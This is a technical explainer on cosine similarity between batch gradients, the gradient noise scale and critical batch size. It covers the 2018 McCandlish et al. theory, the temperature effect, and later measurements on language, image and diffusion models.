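# Cosine similarity between batch gradients as a measure of signal and noise in neural network training

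## Batch gradients and what their cosine similarity measures

The cosine similarity between batch gradients measures how closely the weight changes computed from two random samples of training data point in the same direction. It ranges from 1 for identical directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. Researchers use cosine similarity, or the closely related gradient noise scale, to choose how much data to process in each training step, to decide when to stop training, and in some methods to discard updates on which the samples' gradients conflict. They treat a high cosine as a sign of something the data have in common and a low cosine as a sign of noise. How accurate this interpretation is depends heavily on the batch size, and also on how the noise is spread over the weights and where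 the two gradients come from.

### Training on batches

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the output is on an example, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss low. The gradient is a vector containing the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore repeatedly moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. The learning rate, η, is the factor that converts the gradient into a change in the weights.

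Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients into a batch gradient g, and uses g to take a step. Most practical versions add momentum. *Orthogonalising gradients to speedup neural network optimisation* (Tuddenham, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2022) builds on a form of momentum in which the optimizer keeps a velocity. At each step it multiplies the velocity by a decay factor γ, often 0.9, adds η times the new gradient, and subtracts the result from the weights. Each update is a weighted sum of recent batch gradients, with the most weight on the newest.

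Large models train on many processors at once. In data-parallel training, every processor holds a copy of the weights and computes the gradient on its own part of the batch, called a microbatch. The system then averages these gradients and updates all the copies together. Before the averaging, each processor has a gradient computed from different data at identical weights. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of noise measurements from more than 400 training runs. Its measurements use these gradients, which training has to compute anyway.

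### Signal, noise and the noise scale

The standard way to separate signal from noise comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Let G be the true gradient, the average gradient over the whole distribution that batches come from. A batch gradient is then

g = G + ξ

where ξ, the gradient noise, differs from batch to batch and averages to zero. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the gradient of a single example. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries, which is also the expected squared length of one example's noise. Averaging B independent examples divides the covariance by B, so the noise in a batch gradient has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/B. The signal, |G|², stays the same whatever the batch size. The two are equal when B reaches

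B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

and this number is the gradient noise scale. A noise scale of 10,000 means that it takes a batch of 10,000 examples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

The division by B assumes independent draws. Many training runs instead shuffle a finite dataset of N examples and go through it without repeats. The deviations of the N examples' gradients from their mean add up to zero, so the deviations of any two different examples are slightly negatively correlated. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that this multiplies the noise by a further factor of (N − B)/(N − 1). The noise vanishes at B = N because a batch that contains the whole dataset has exactly the dataset's gradient. The correction hardly matters for batches much smaller than the dataset, and McCandlish and colleagues leave it out.

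### Agreement between two batches

Two independent batches of size B, evaluated at the same weights, have gradients g₁ and g₂. The cosine similarity of these gradients is their inner product g₁·g₂ divided by the product of their lengths. A small step of −ηg₁ changes the loss on the second batch by about −η g₁·g₂, so a positive inner product means that a small gradient step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other.

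Writing each gradient as signal plus noise gives

g₁·g₂ = |G|² + G·ξ₂ + ξ₁·G + ξ₁·ξ₂

The last three terms average to zero, since the two noises are independent and each has mean zero. Hence E[g₁·g₂] = |G|², where E stands for the average over random draws; *Gradient correlation is a key ingredient to accelerate SGD with momentum* (2024) uses the same identity for pairs of single examples. In the squared length of one gradient, by contrast, the noise multiplies itself and does not cancel, so E|g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Dividing the first average by the second gives the agreement, ρ:

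ρ ≈ |G|² / (|G|² + tr(Σ)/B) = 1 / (1 + B_simple/B)

Agreement is therefore the fraction of a batch gradient's squared length that comes from signal. The formula can also be solved for the noise scale, which is B(1 − ρ)/ρ for a measured ρ.

| Batch size, as a share of the noise scale | Agreement ρ | Angle between the two batch gradients | Cosine of one batch gradient with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
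| 1% | 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 84.8° | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 60.0° | 0.71 |
| 1,000% | 0.91 | 24.6° | 0.95 |

The same network, with the same weights and data, can show a cosine similarity of 0.01 or 0.9 depending only on the batch size. Aach and colleagues trained language models on batches of about 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured noise scales of up to about a million tokens. At a noise scale of one million, the smallest of those batches would give ρ = 0.03 and the largest 0.68. Any fixed threshold on the cosine is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the ratio of batch size to noise scale.

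The last step of the derivation replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which are not generally equal. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) bound the difference in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. If the squared lengths stay within 1% of their expected value, and the inner product differs from its own expected value by no more than 1% of that expected squared length, the cosine is off by at most about 0.02. An error of that size is small when ρ is 0.5, but it is two thirds of the value when ρ is 0.03. The approximation works best when the noise spreads over many directions, because the length of a batch gradient then varies little between batches. It gets worse when most of the noise comes from a few directions or a few extreme examples.

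The same problem affects estimates of the noise scale, since the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased. The usual remedy is to average each estimate before dividing. Aach and colleagues keep separate moving averages of |G|² and tr(Σ), and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a paper on language-model training, averages each of them over 4,096 batches before taking the ratio. When logging gradient statistics, it is better to store the inner products and squared lengths than the cosines, because their averages can't be recovered from the cosines.

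### One batch against the true gradient

For training, what matters is less whether two noisy gradients resemble each other than whether each resembles G. The inner product g·G also averages to |G|², but now only one of the two vectors contains noise. The cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient is therefore about

1 / √(1 + B_simple/B) = √ρ

The square root makes a large difference when the cosine similarity between batch gradients is small. Two batch gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.03 are almost perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with the true gradient G. To first order, the loss reduction from a step of fixed length is proportional to the step's cosine similarity with G, so a step along either batch gradient achieves about 17% of the reduction from an equally long step along G.

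Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this relation in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained small networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to make a simulated two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run. They used about two million recorded attempts at the task to compute a near-exact reference for the true gradient. They then estimated the noise scale once, from batches of 65,536 attempts, and used it to predict the cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. These results strongly support the algebra, though the networks were tiny compared with language models. The noise scale varied greatly with the task. For one of their methods on HalfCheetah, it was 144 when an attempt lasted 5 actions and 4,032 when it lasted 200. By the formula, that increase lowers the cosine between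 the gradients of two batches of 1,024 attempts from 0.88 to 0.20.

The factor c in front of their formula accounts for bias. Some reinforcement-learning methods use a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. This reduces noise, but errors in the predictions can bias the gradient, so that the direction of its average, even over unlimited data, differs somewhat from that of G. The factor c is the cosine between that average and G, and it equals 1 for an unbiased method. As batches grow, the cosine between a batch gradient and G rises only to c, while the cosine between two batch gradients still rises to 1. Two batch gradients can therefore agree almost perfectly and both point in the wrong direction if they share the same bias.

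For image classification, *Gradient Noise Convolution (GNC)* (2019) tracks the cosine between the gradient of the full training set and that of a batch of 8,192 images. The cosine dropped sharply when the training schedule cut the learning rate, and it dropped less for larger batches. Both effects fit the formula, because McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises when the learning rate falls. A drop in the cosine right after such a cut is therefore weak evidence that the network has nothing left to learn.

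### Averaging many batches

The mean of k independent batch gradients is simply the gradient of a batch k times as large. Putting kB in place of B, and expressing B_simple/B through ρ, gives the cosine between that mean and the true gradient:

√( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how lengthening a test changes its reliability. With ρ = 0.03, the squared length of the noise in one batch gradient is about 32 times that of the signal. The cosine with the true gradient is 0.49 for the mean of ten batches, 0.87 for 100 batches, and 0.98 for 1,000 batches. Near-zero agreement between single batches therefore means that a single batch is small compared with the noise scale, not that the signal is absent.

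Training can benefit from the mean gradient without computing it explicitly. A hundred short steps on single batches move the weights by the sum of a hundred batch gradients, which points the same way as their mean, provided that G changes little between steps. McCandlish and colleagues note that with very small batches, each update is mostly noise, but successive updates average the noise out and move the weights in the right direction overall. Momentum does some of this averaging within each update. At γ = 0.9, its weighted sum suppresses noise as well as a plain average of 19 batches, which would raise the cosine in the example from 0.17 to 0.61.

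A low cosine can also hide signal because the weights with the largest raw gradients dominate any cosine taken over a whole network. In a hypothetical example from Song and colleagues, a group of weights carries one millionth of the total noise variance, the signal in each of them is ten times its noise, and no other weight has any signal. The cosine over the whole network is then about 0.0001. Yet Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, would move that group steadily and at nearly full speed. The cosine of raw gradients can therefore be a poor guide to the coherence of the actual updates.

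### How large a cosine arises by chance

When G is zero, two batch gradients are independent noise. Their cosine averages to zero, but single measurements scatter around it. If the noise is independent and equally large in all D weights, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√D. This holds for random vectors in general, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on text search, derives the exact distribution and obtains a standard deviation of 0.036 for vectors with 768 entries. Tuddenham and colleagues propose four standard deviations, 4/√D, as a threshold for significance, and note that a cosine of 0.1 is well above this threshold for vectors with 10,000 entries. For a network with a billion weights, the threshold would be about 0.00013, so almost any positive cosine would count as proof of signal.

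That conclusion would be too quick, because gradient noise is not equally large everywhere. Under pure noise the inner product of two batch gradients has a standard deviation of √tr(Σ²)/B, and the typical squared length of each is tr(Σ)/B. The batch size cancels, which leaves

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)

The inverse square of this expression, tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), acts as an effective number of dimensions and is also called the participation ratio. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and D when the variation is the same in every direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) uses such an effective dimension for the overlap of random directions in quantum computing.

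If one direction carries a tenth of the noise variance, the cosine between two pure-noise gradients has a standard deviation of at least 0.1, even in a network with a billion weights. A single measured cosine of 0.03 is then no evidence of a signal. With an effective dimension of 1,000, the same value would be about one standard deviation from zero. It could come from batches with no signal, or from batches whose gradients each have a cosine of 0.17 with the true gradient.

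Averaging over many pairs of microbatches makes it easier to distinguish signal from noise. Eight microbatches form 28 pairs, and under pure noise the inner products of different pairs are uncorrelated, even when two pairs share a microbatch. The standard deviation of their average is therefore about five times smaller than that of a single pair, and averaging over many steps reduces it further. Larger batches also help because they raise ρ without changing the chance level.

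The squared length of the mean of M batch gradients overestimates |G|² by the noise variance of one batch divided by M, because averaging does not cancel all the noise. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, subtracts this excess when measuring the signal and noise of several components of a language model's gradient from 256 independent batches at fixed weights. The average inner product over pairs of different batches needs no such correction, because it never includes the product of a batch gradient with itself.

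### The same weights or successive steps

Everything so far concerns two gradients at the same weights. Many training programs instead record the cosine between the gradients of two consecutive updates, because this requires only one gradient per step. The weights change from one gradient to the next. Song and colleagues show that this successive-step cosine is close to ρ when the true gradient changes slowly and the gradients' lengths and inner products stay near their averages.

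Fresh data for the second batch does not make the two gradients independent, however. The noise of the first batch helped to decide where the weights went, and so it affects the true gradient at the place where the second measurement happens. For plain gradient descent, a first-order expansion gives

E[g_t · g_(t−1)] ≈ |G|² − η ( GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The last term comes entirely from noise. Picture the weights near the floor of a valley: a noisy step carries them up one side, and the next gradient tends to point back down. There G is close to zero, so two batches at the same weights would show an agreement of about zero, while the successive-step cosine is negative. It reflects the learning rate and the curvature as well as signal and noise.

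Momentum can instead inflate the cosine. If a program compares consecutive velocities rather than consecutive gradients, noise alone produces a cosine of about γ, the momentum coefficient (commonly 0.9), because each velocity consists mostly of the previous one. Song and colleagues therefore compute the cosine between gradients before the optimizer processes them.

### Signal in the training set and signal on new data

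The true gradient G is an average over the distribution that batches come from, so its meaning depends on that distribution. When a language model trains for a single pass over a huge body of text, every batch is new to it, and G is the gradient of the loss on text it has not seen. When a network trains for many passes over a finite dataset, G is the mean gradient over that dataset, including whatever is peculiar to its examples. McCandlish and colleagues state that their argument concerns the training loss and does not address generalization, the performance of a model on data it did not train on.

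Batch gradients can have positive cosine similarity on average even when nothing in them would help on new data. Suppose that the gradients of N examples are pure noise, at weights chosen without reference to those examples. The mean of these gradients has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/N. Two batches of size B drawn from the dataset with replacement will then have a cosine similarity of about B/(B + N), which is 0.09 for batches of 5,000 from a dataset of 50,000. The similarity arises because two such batches have around 500 examples in common. If the batches share no examples, the expected inner product of their gradients is zero.

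That safeguard weakens once training starts to repeat data. By then the weights depend on the examples in both batches, so the two gradients are no longer the independent samples that the derivation requires. A more direct check compares the gradient of a training batch with that of a held-out batch. Their expected inner product is G_train·G_new, which to first order gives the rate at which a training step lowers the loss on unseen data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* also measures the noise scale on unseen data. Agreement between training batches is not equivalent to this comparison by definition, and experiments are needed to show whether it tracks the difference between shared structure and memorized examples in practice.

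## OpenAI's measurement of gradient noise in 2018

By 2018, researchers had trained image classifiers on batches of up to 64,000 images, and OpenAI had used batches of more than a million time steps to train agents that play the video game Dota 2. Nobody could tell in advance how large a batch a new task would tolerate, so people found the limit by trial and error. McCandlish and colleagues derived a way to predict this limit from the gradient noise and tested it on tasks ranging from handwritten digits to Dota 2. Their derivation also gives the best step size for a noisy gradient, which matters for any rule that acts on the agreement between batch gradients.

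### The best step along a noisy gradient

Suppose that training moves the weights θ by −εV, where V is some direction and ε is the step size. To second order, the loss becomes

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

The term in ε is the gain from moving downhill. The term in ε² is the cost of curvature, since a long enough step overshoots the floor of the valley and climbs the other side. If V is the true gradient G, the loss falls most at

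ε_max = |G|² / (GᵀHG)

Training only has a batch gradient, g = G + ξ. On average over batches, the gain from moving downhill stays at ε|G|², because the noise averages to zero. The curvature cost rises, because the noise enters it squared and contributes tr(HΣ)/B:

E[L(θ − εg)] ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² ( GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B )

Noise therefore does its damage by pushing the weights sideways up the walls of the valley. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size,

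ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

Putting this step size back into the formula gives the expected reduction in loss,

ΔL_opt = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where ΔL_max = |G|⁴ / (2GᵀHG)

Like B_simple, B_noise is a ratio of noise to signal, but it weights each direction by its curvature, so noise along a flat direction contributes little. A batch of size B_noise achieves half of the largest possible reduction in loss from one step. Doubling a much smaller batch nearly doubles the reduction, while doubling a much larger one adds almost nothing. Steps longer than 2ε_opt raise the loss on average.

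Computing H for a large network takes a lot of compute. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out of the fraction, which leaves B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|². McCandlish and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they found that B_noise and B_simple typically differ only by a small constant factor.

Under the same assumption, 1/(1 + B_simple/B) is the agreement ρ, so

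ε_opt = ρ · ε_max

and the expected reduction in loss shrinks by the same factor. At ρ = 0.03, the best step is 3% as long as the noise-free formula prescribes (measured as a multiple of the gradient), and it gains 3% as much. About 33 such steps achieve what one noise-free step would, provided that G changes little in the meantime. Skipping the step gains nothing. Low agreement is thus a reason for a smaller step, and only when ρ is exactly zero does the best step vanish.

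Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, derive this kind of factor without using curvature. They look for the rescaling that minimizes the expected squared distance between the rescaled noisy gradient and the true one. For each weight, the best factor is the squared true gradient divided by the sum of that square and the variance. Using one factor for the whole gradient gives |G|²/(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B), which is ρ again. With separate factors, a weight with a clear signal keeps nearly its full step, even if noise dominates the rest of the network. Both versions depend on the true gradient and the variance, which must be estimated during training.

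### Trading steps for examples

The same formula predicts the cost of a whole training run. To make as much progress as one noise-free step, training with batches of size B needs 1 + B_noise/B steps and therefore B + B_noise examples. Eliminating B gives a hyperbola,

(S/S_min − 1) (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S and E are the numbers of steps and examples needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which requires huge batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which requires tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum of both.

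With a constant noise scale of 1,000, for example, training with batches of 100 takes 11 times the minimum number of steps but only 10% more than the minimum number of examples. Training with batches of 10,000 takes 10% more than the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples. The theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale, suitably averaged over the run.

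### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, with the solution

|G|² ≈ ( B_big |g_big|² − B_small |g_small|² ) / ( B_big − B_small )

tr(Σ) ≈ ( |g_small|² − |g_big|² ) / ( 1/B_small − 1/B_big )

In data-parallel training, the small batch is the microbatch on one device, and the big batch is the whole batch.

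If eight devices each process 100 examples, and the squared length averages 41 for the microbatch gradients and is 6 for their mean, then |G|² is (800 × 6 − 100 × 41)/700 = 1 and tr(Σ) is 35/0.00875 = 4,000, so the noise scale is 4,000 examples. The cosine between microbatch gradients gives the same result. When the small-batch squared length is averaged over all the microbatches, the estimate of |G|² is algebraically identical to the average inner product between the gradients of different microbatches. Here that inner product is 1 and the average squared length is 41, so the cosine is about 0.024, which also corresponds to a noise scale of 4,000.

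The estimate of |G|² is noisy because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the squared length of the mean is 5.5 on one step and 6.5 on the next, with everything else unchanged. The estimated noise scales are then about 9,500 and 2,500, and their average is about 6,000, which is 50% above the correct value. A squared length of 5 would make the estimate of |G|² negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average the estimates of |G|² and tr(Σ) separately before dividing. In this example the averages are 1 and 4,000, which give the correct noise scale of 4,000.

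In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) simulated gradients with a known noise scale to test how the two batch sizes affect the estimate. For a fixed number of processed examples, the error was always lowest when the small batch was as small as possible, and the size of the big batch made no difference. The best small batch is therefore a single example. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* uses this, with a big batch of 64. Aach and colleagues varied the smoothing and found that longer averaging steadies the estimate but makes it slower to follow real changes.

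### How well the noise scale predicted useful batch sizes

To find the critical batch sizes, McCandlish and colleagues trained each task at many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each one. They took the fastest run to each of several performance targets and fitted the hyperbola to the numbers of steps and examples those runs used. They measured the noise scale from a single run with a well-tuned learning rate.

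The tasks included classifying images from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs). An autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness of its own, learned to compress and reconstruct the SVHN images. A language model learned to predict text from the Billion Word dataset, and reinforcement-learning agents played seven Atari games and two versions of Dota.

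| Task | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, average | Average noise scale ÷ critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images) | 50 | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| SVHN (images) | 300 | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 400 | 2,000 | 900 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (images) | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder (images) | 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder (images) | 10 | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |
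| Billion Word (tokens) | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
| Atari (frames) | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota, one against one (frames) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota, five against five (frames) | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | not measured |

The average noise scales range from 2 to 24,000,000, and ranking the tasks by critical batch size gives nearly the same order. McCandlish and colleagues describe the prediction as accurate to an order of magnitude. That is slightly generous, since the predictions for the two autoencoders are off by a factor of 20, and the ratio in the last column varies 160-fold, which they could not explain. The five-against-five Dota result is not a proper test of the prediction, because the team could not afford the runs needed to measure the critical batch size and used its existing batch size as a lower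 bound. A researcher could use the noise scale to decide whether a batch size should be in the thousands or the millions, but not to choose between 1,000 and 5,000.

Other parts of the theory matched the experiments better. The hyperbola fitted most tasks very well. With plain gradient descent or momentum, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and then levelled off, as the formula for ε_opt predicts. With Adam, it rose more slowly, as a power of the batch size between 0.5 and 1, and usually stopped rising at batch sizes somewhat below the noise scale.

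### Why the noise scale grows during training

In most tasks the noise scale rose by a factor of ten or more during training. On ImageNet it rose from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase and reached hundreds of thousands, even millions, in the final fine-tuning. One reason is that |G| shrinks as the weights approach a minimum, while the differences between examples remain. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) explains the rise more intuitively. A network first learns features such as edges, which it can learn from a few images, and later learns objects, for which many more images carry new information.

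Model size seemed to affect the noise scale only through the loss. McCandlish and colleagues compared three sizes of LSTM, an older kind of language model, and found that they had about the same noise scale at the same loss. The larger models ended with higher noise scales because they reached lower losses.

The noise itself can also change during training, usually by growing. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) measured the variance of batch gradients and found that it rose during training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially after cuts in the learning rate. On MNIST the variance fell, even relative to the squared gradient, whereas the 2018 experiments, which used a different network, found that the noise scale rose on MNIST.

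If the noise scale grows, the batch size should arguably grow with it. For a fixed amount of progress, adding one example to the batch requires about one more example in total and saves B_noise/B² steps. The best schedule keeps the ratio of steps saved to extra examples constant, so B should rise with the square root of the noise scale. For SVHN, McCandlish and colleagues calculated that this would save only about 4%. Their experiments showed a modest benefit, in some cases more than the theory could explain, perhaps because their schedule also changed the learning rate.

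### The limits of looking one step ahead

The derivation finds the step that gives the largest immediate drop in loss, which is generally not the best choice for a whole run. McCandlish and colleagues give the extreme case of training that follows the true gradient and always uses the step length that lowers the loss most. The first few steps work very well, but the steps quickly become tiny and progress almost stops.

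In their ordinary training runs at a fixed learning rate, however, the average update settled at about twice the locally best length, both for an LSTM trained with Adam and for an image classifier trained with plain gradient descent. By the formula above, a step of 2ε_opt leaves the expected loss unchanged, yet both networks kept learning. The weights probably swing back and forth across steep directions, which dominate the update, while making slow progress along flat ones. The factor ρ is therefore a good reason not to discard a noisy gradient, but it shouldn't be used to set the learning rate throughout training.

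Uneven curvature also makes B_simple a less reliable approximation of B_noise, and different parts of a gradient can have very different noise scales. For SVHN with plain gradient descent, OpenAI estimated B_noise directly by trying many step lengths along gradients from batches of different sizes, and this estimate predicted the critical batch size better than B_simple did. The researchers were less concerned about the terms beyond second order because single updates are usually small.

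The theory covers only the training loss, but McCandlish and colleagues repeated the analysis with test error on the three small image datasets. The critical batch sizes were mostly similar to those for training loss, with a small dip at the end of training. This is some evidence that a batch size chosen using training loss also suits test error.

### The temperature effect

The learning rate changes the noise scale, which is the most important caveat when interpreting a gradient cosine. McCandlish and colleagues explain this with a "temperature" of training, which for plain gradient descent with small batches is about η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a high temperature, the weights bounce around high on the walls of a valley in the loss, where the true gradient is large compared with the noise. Lowering the temperature lets them settle near the floor, where the true gradient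 is small. The measured noise scale is therefore roughly proportional to 1/temperature, even though the data are the same.

A relation from Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, makes this precise for plain gradient descent on a plateau, where the distribution of the weights no longer changes. The expected loss must then stay the same from one step to the next, so the average gain from moving downhill equals the average cost of curvature. To second order,

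average of |G|² = (η/2) × average of gᵀHg

If the curvature is h in every direction, the right-hand side is ηh/2 times the average squared length of a batch gradient. Dividing by that squared length gives

ρ = ηh/2, and so B_simple = B (2/(ηh) − 1) ≈ 2B/(ηh) for small ηh

On such a plateau, the agreement between training batches depends on the learning rate and the curvature, not on how noisy the data are. Noisier data push the weights further up the steep sides of the loss surface, until the true gradient has grown in proportion to the noise. Real networks usually keep making progress along flat directions, so the relation holds only approximately. McCandlish and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when the gradient points mostly along steep directions, where the weights reach this balance soonest.

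The OpenAI researchers tested how temperature affects the noise scale by lowering it 16-fold for a short stretch of training. In separate runs with an SVHN classifier and the Billion Word language model, they reduced the learning rate, increased the batch size, or did some of each. In every case the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the original settings. This return is evidence that the rise did not come from a lasting change in what the network had learned, which would not have reversed so easily.

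Gray and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a language model with 111 million weights and found that the noise scale responded to the learning rate as predicted, but not to the batch size. Yet in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), dividing the learning rate by 16 produced nearly the same validation-loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16. Similar loss curves therefore do not guarantee similar noise scales. ("Noise scale" here means B_simple, whereas the 2026 paper uses the term for the ratio η/B.)

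A learning rate that is too low inflates the noise scale, and noise scales are comparable only between well-tuned runs. Aach and colleagues later found that the noise scale of one language model varied nearly tenfold with the learning rate, while well-tuned runs gave similar values.

### A falling cosine on CIFAR-100

In 2019, *Gradient Noise Convolution (GNC)* trained a ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photographs for 160 passes through the data, and divided the learning rate by ten after 80 passes and again after 120. Each batch of 8,192 images consisted of 256 microbatches of 32. The cosine between the batch gradient and the full gradient fell at each cut in the learning rate. The temperature effect may explain these drops.

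To find the cause of the drops, the researchers removed momentum, batch normalization, weight decay and data augmentation, keeping only the learning-rate schedule. The drops remained at batch sizes of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, but were milder for larger batches. The starting learning rates were proportional to the batch sizes, so all three runs had about the same temperature and should have had similar noise scales. The largest batch's gradient would then be closest to the full gradient.

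The temperature effect would produce a large drop in the cosine. If the batch size equals the noise scale before the learning rate is cut, the cosine with the full gradient is about 0.71. A tenfold cut eventually raises the noise scale about tenfold, which lowers the cosine to about 0.30. The authors suggested instead that smaller steps let the weights fall into a narrower, more complicated region, or that the network had moved on from simple features to complex ones. They left the mechanism to future work and did not try restoring the learning rate to see whether the cosine recovered. The reversal in the 2018 experiments favours temperature as the main cause, though those experiments used other networks and datasets.

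The drop also affected their training method, which shifts each worker's copy of the weights by that worker's gradient noise before computing the next gradient. Late in training, these shifts hardly changed the loss, so the researchers tried switching to random noise after 120 passes. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 8,192, this raised the average accuracy from 71.4% to 71.9%, with a gain in all five runs. On CIFAR-10 with the same batch size, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.0% to 90.9%.

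A rule that stopped training at the first sharp fall in the cosine would have ended these runs at a cut in the learning rate. Faghri and colleagues note that the loss usually drops immediately after such a cut.

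## Tests of the noise scale on language, image and diffusion models

OpenAI measured the noise scale while training GPT-3 and used it to guide the batch size, as Gray and colleagues recount. GPT-3 is a transformer, like most current language models, and is far larger than the networks in the 2018 tests. Developers usually train transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent, and B_simple also assumes equal curvature in every direction, which these models do not have. Later comparisons of the noise scale with directly measured critical batch sizes range from a fair match to an error of several orders of magnitude.

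### Branching from checkpoints

The 2018 method of finding a critical batch size requires many complete training runs, which take too much compute for a large language model. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI use less compute by restarting training several times from one saved checkpoint. Each time, they multiply the batch size by a different factor k and the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam. They train each branch on 2 billion tokens and define the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss is at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size. The method assumes that a batch size that meets this criterion after 2 billion tokens would still meet it after longer training.

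The team applied this to OLMo 1B and 7B, open language models with about 1 and 7 billion weights. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for both models. The branches used batches of up to 8,192 documents, so the limit of the tested range didn't cause the plateau.

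The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than this, and for the 7B model it did not clearly follow the same trend. Even a hundredfold gap would put the noise scale at about 41 documents. Two batches of 4,096 documents would then have an agreement of 0.99, and under the 2018 theory, training with batches of that size would take about 100 times the minimum number of examples.

A longer experiment rules that out. The team trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero. One run used batch-size warmup, starting at 1,024 documents and doubling the batch after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens, when the measured critical batch size had grown enough. Two other runs kept the batch size constant.

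| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Warmup gave the lowest loss with 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run. Using 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer steps and raised the final loss by only 0.002. The three final losses lie within 0.008 of each other, less than the tolerance used to define the critical batch size. The small-batch run did best at predicting the correct answers to standard test questions. The experiment is good evidence that OLMo 1B tolerates batches of thousands of documents, but weak evidence that the batch size has to follow the measured curve.

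The 0.01 tolerance also makes the test easier to pass as learning slows down. Late in a long run the loss falls very little over 2 billion tokens, so a branch could learn almost nothing and still pass. This may account for some of the measured rise.

### Noise scales across 433 training runs

Aach and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks. Their OpenGNS collection covers 180 runs of a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, 178 runs of GPT-style language models on web text, and 75 runs of diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models have between 11 million and 1 billion weights. They varied the batch size and learning rate over a dense grid and used the muP parameterization, which is designed to keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider.

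The learning rate strongly affects the noise scale, but runs that used the best learning rate for their batch size followed almost the same noise-scale curve over training, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. In some cases, quadrupling the batch size B and doubling the learning rate η left the curve nearly unchanged. This suggests that the "temperature" of training depends on η/√B for AdamW, rather than on η/B as in plain gradient descent.

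Models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same training loss, which extends the 2018 result for LSTMs to transformers. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for the GPTs and tens of thousands of images for the classifiers, but only hundreds of images for the diffusion models.

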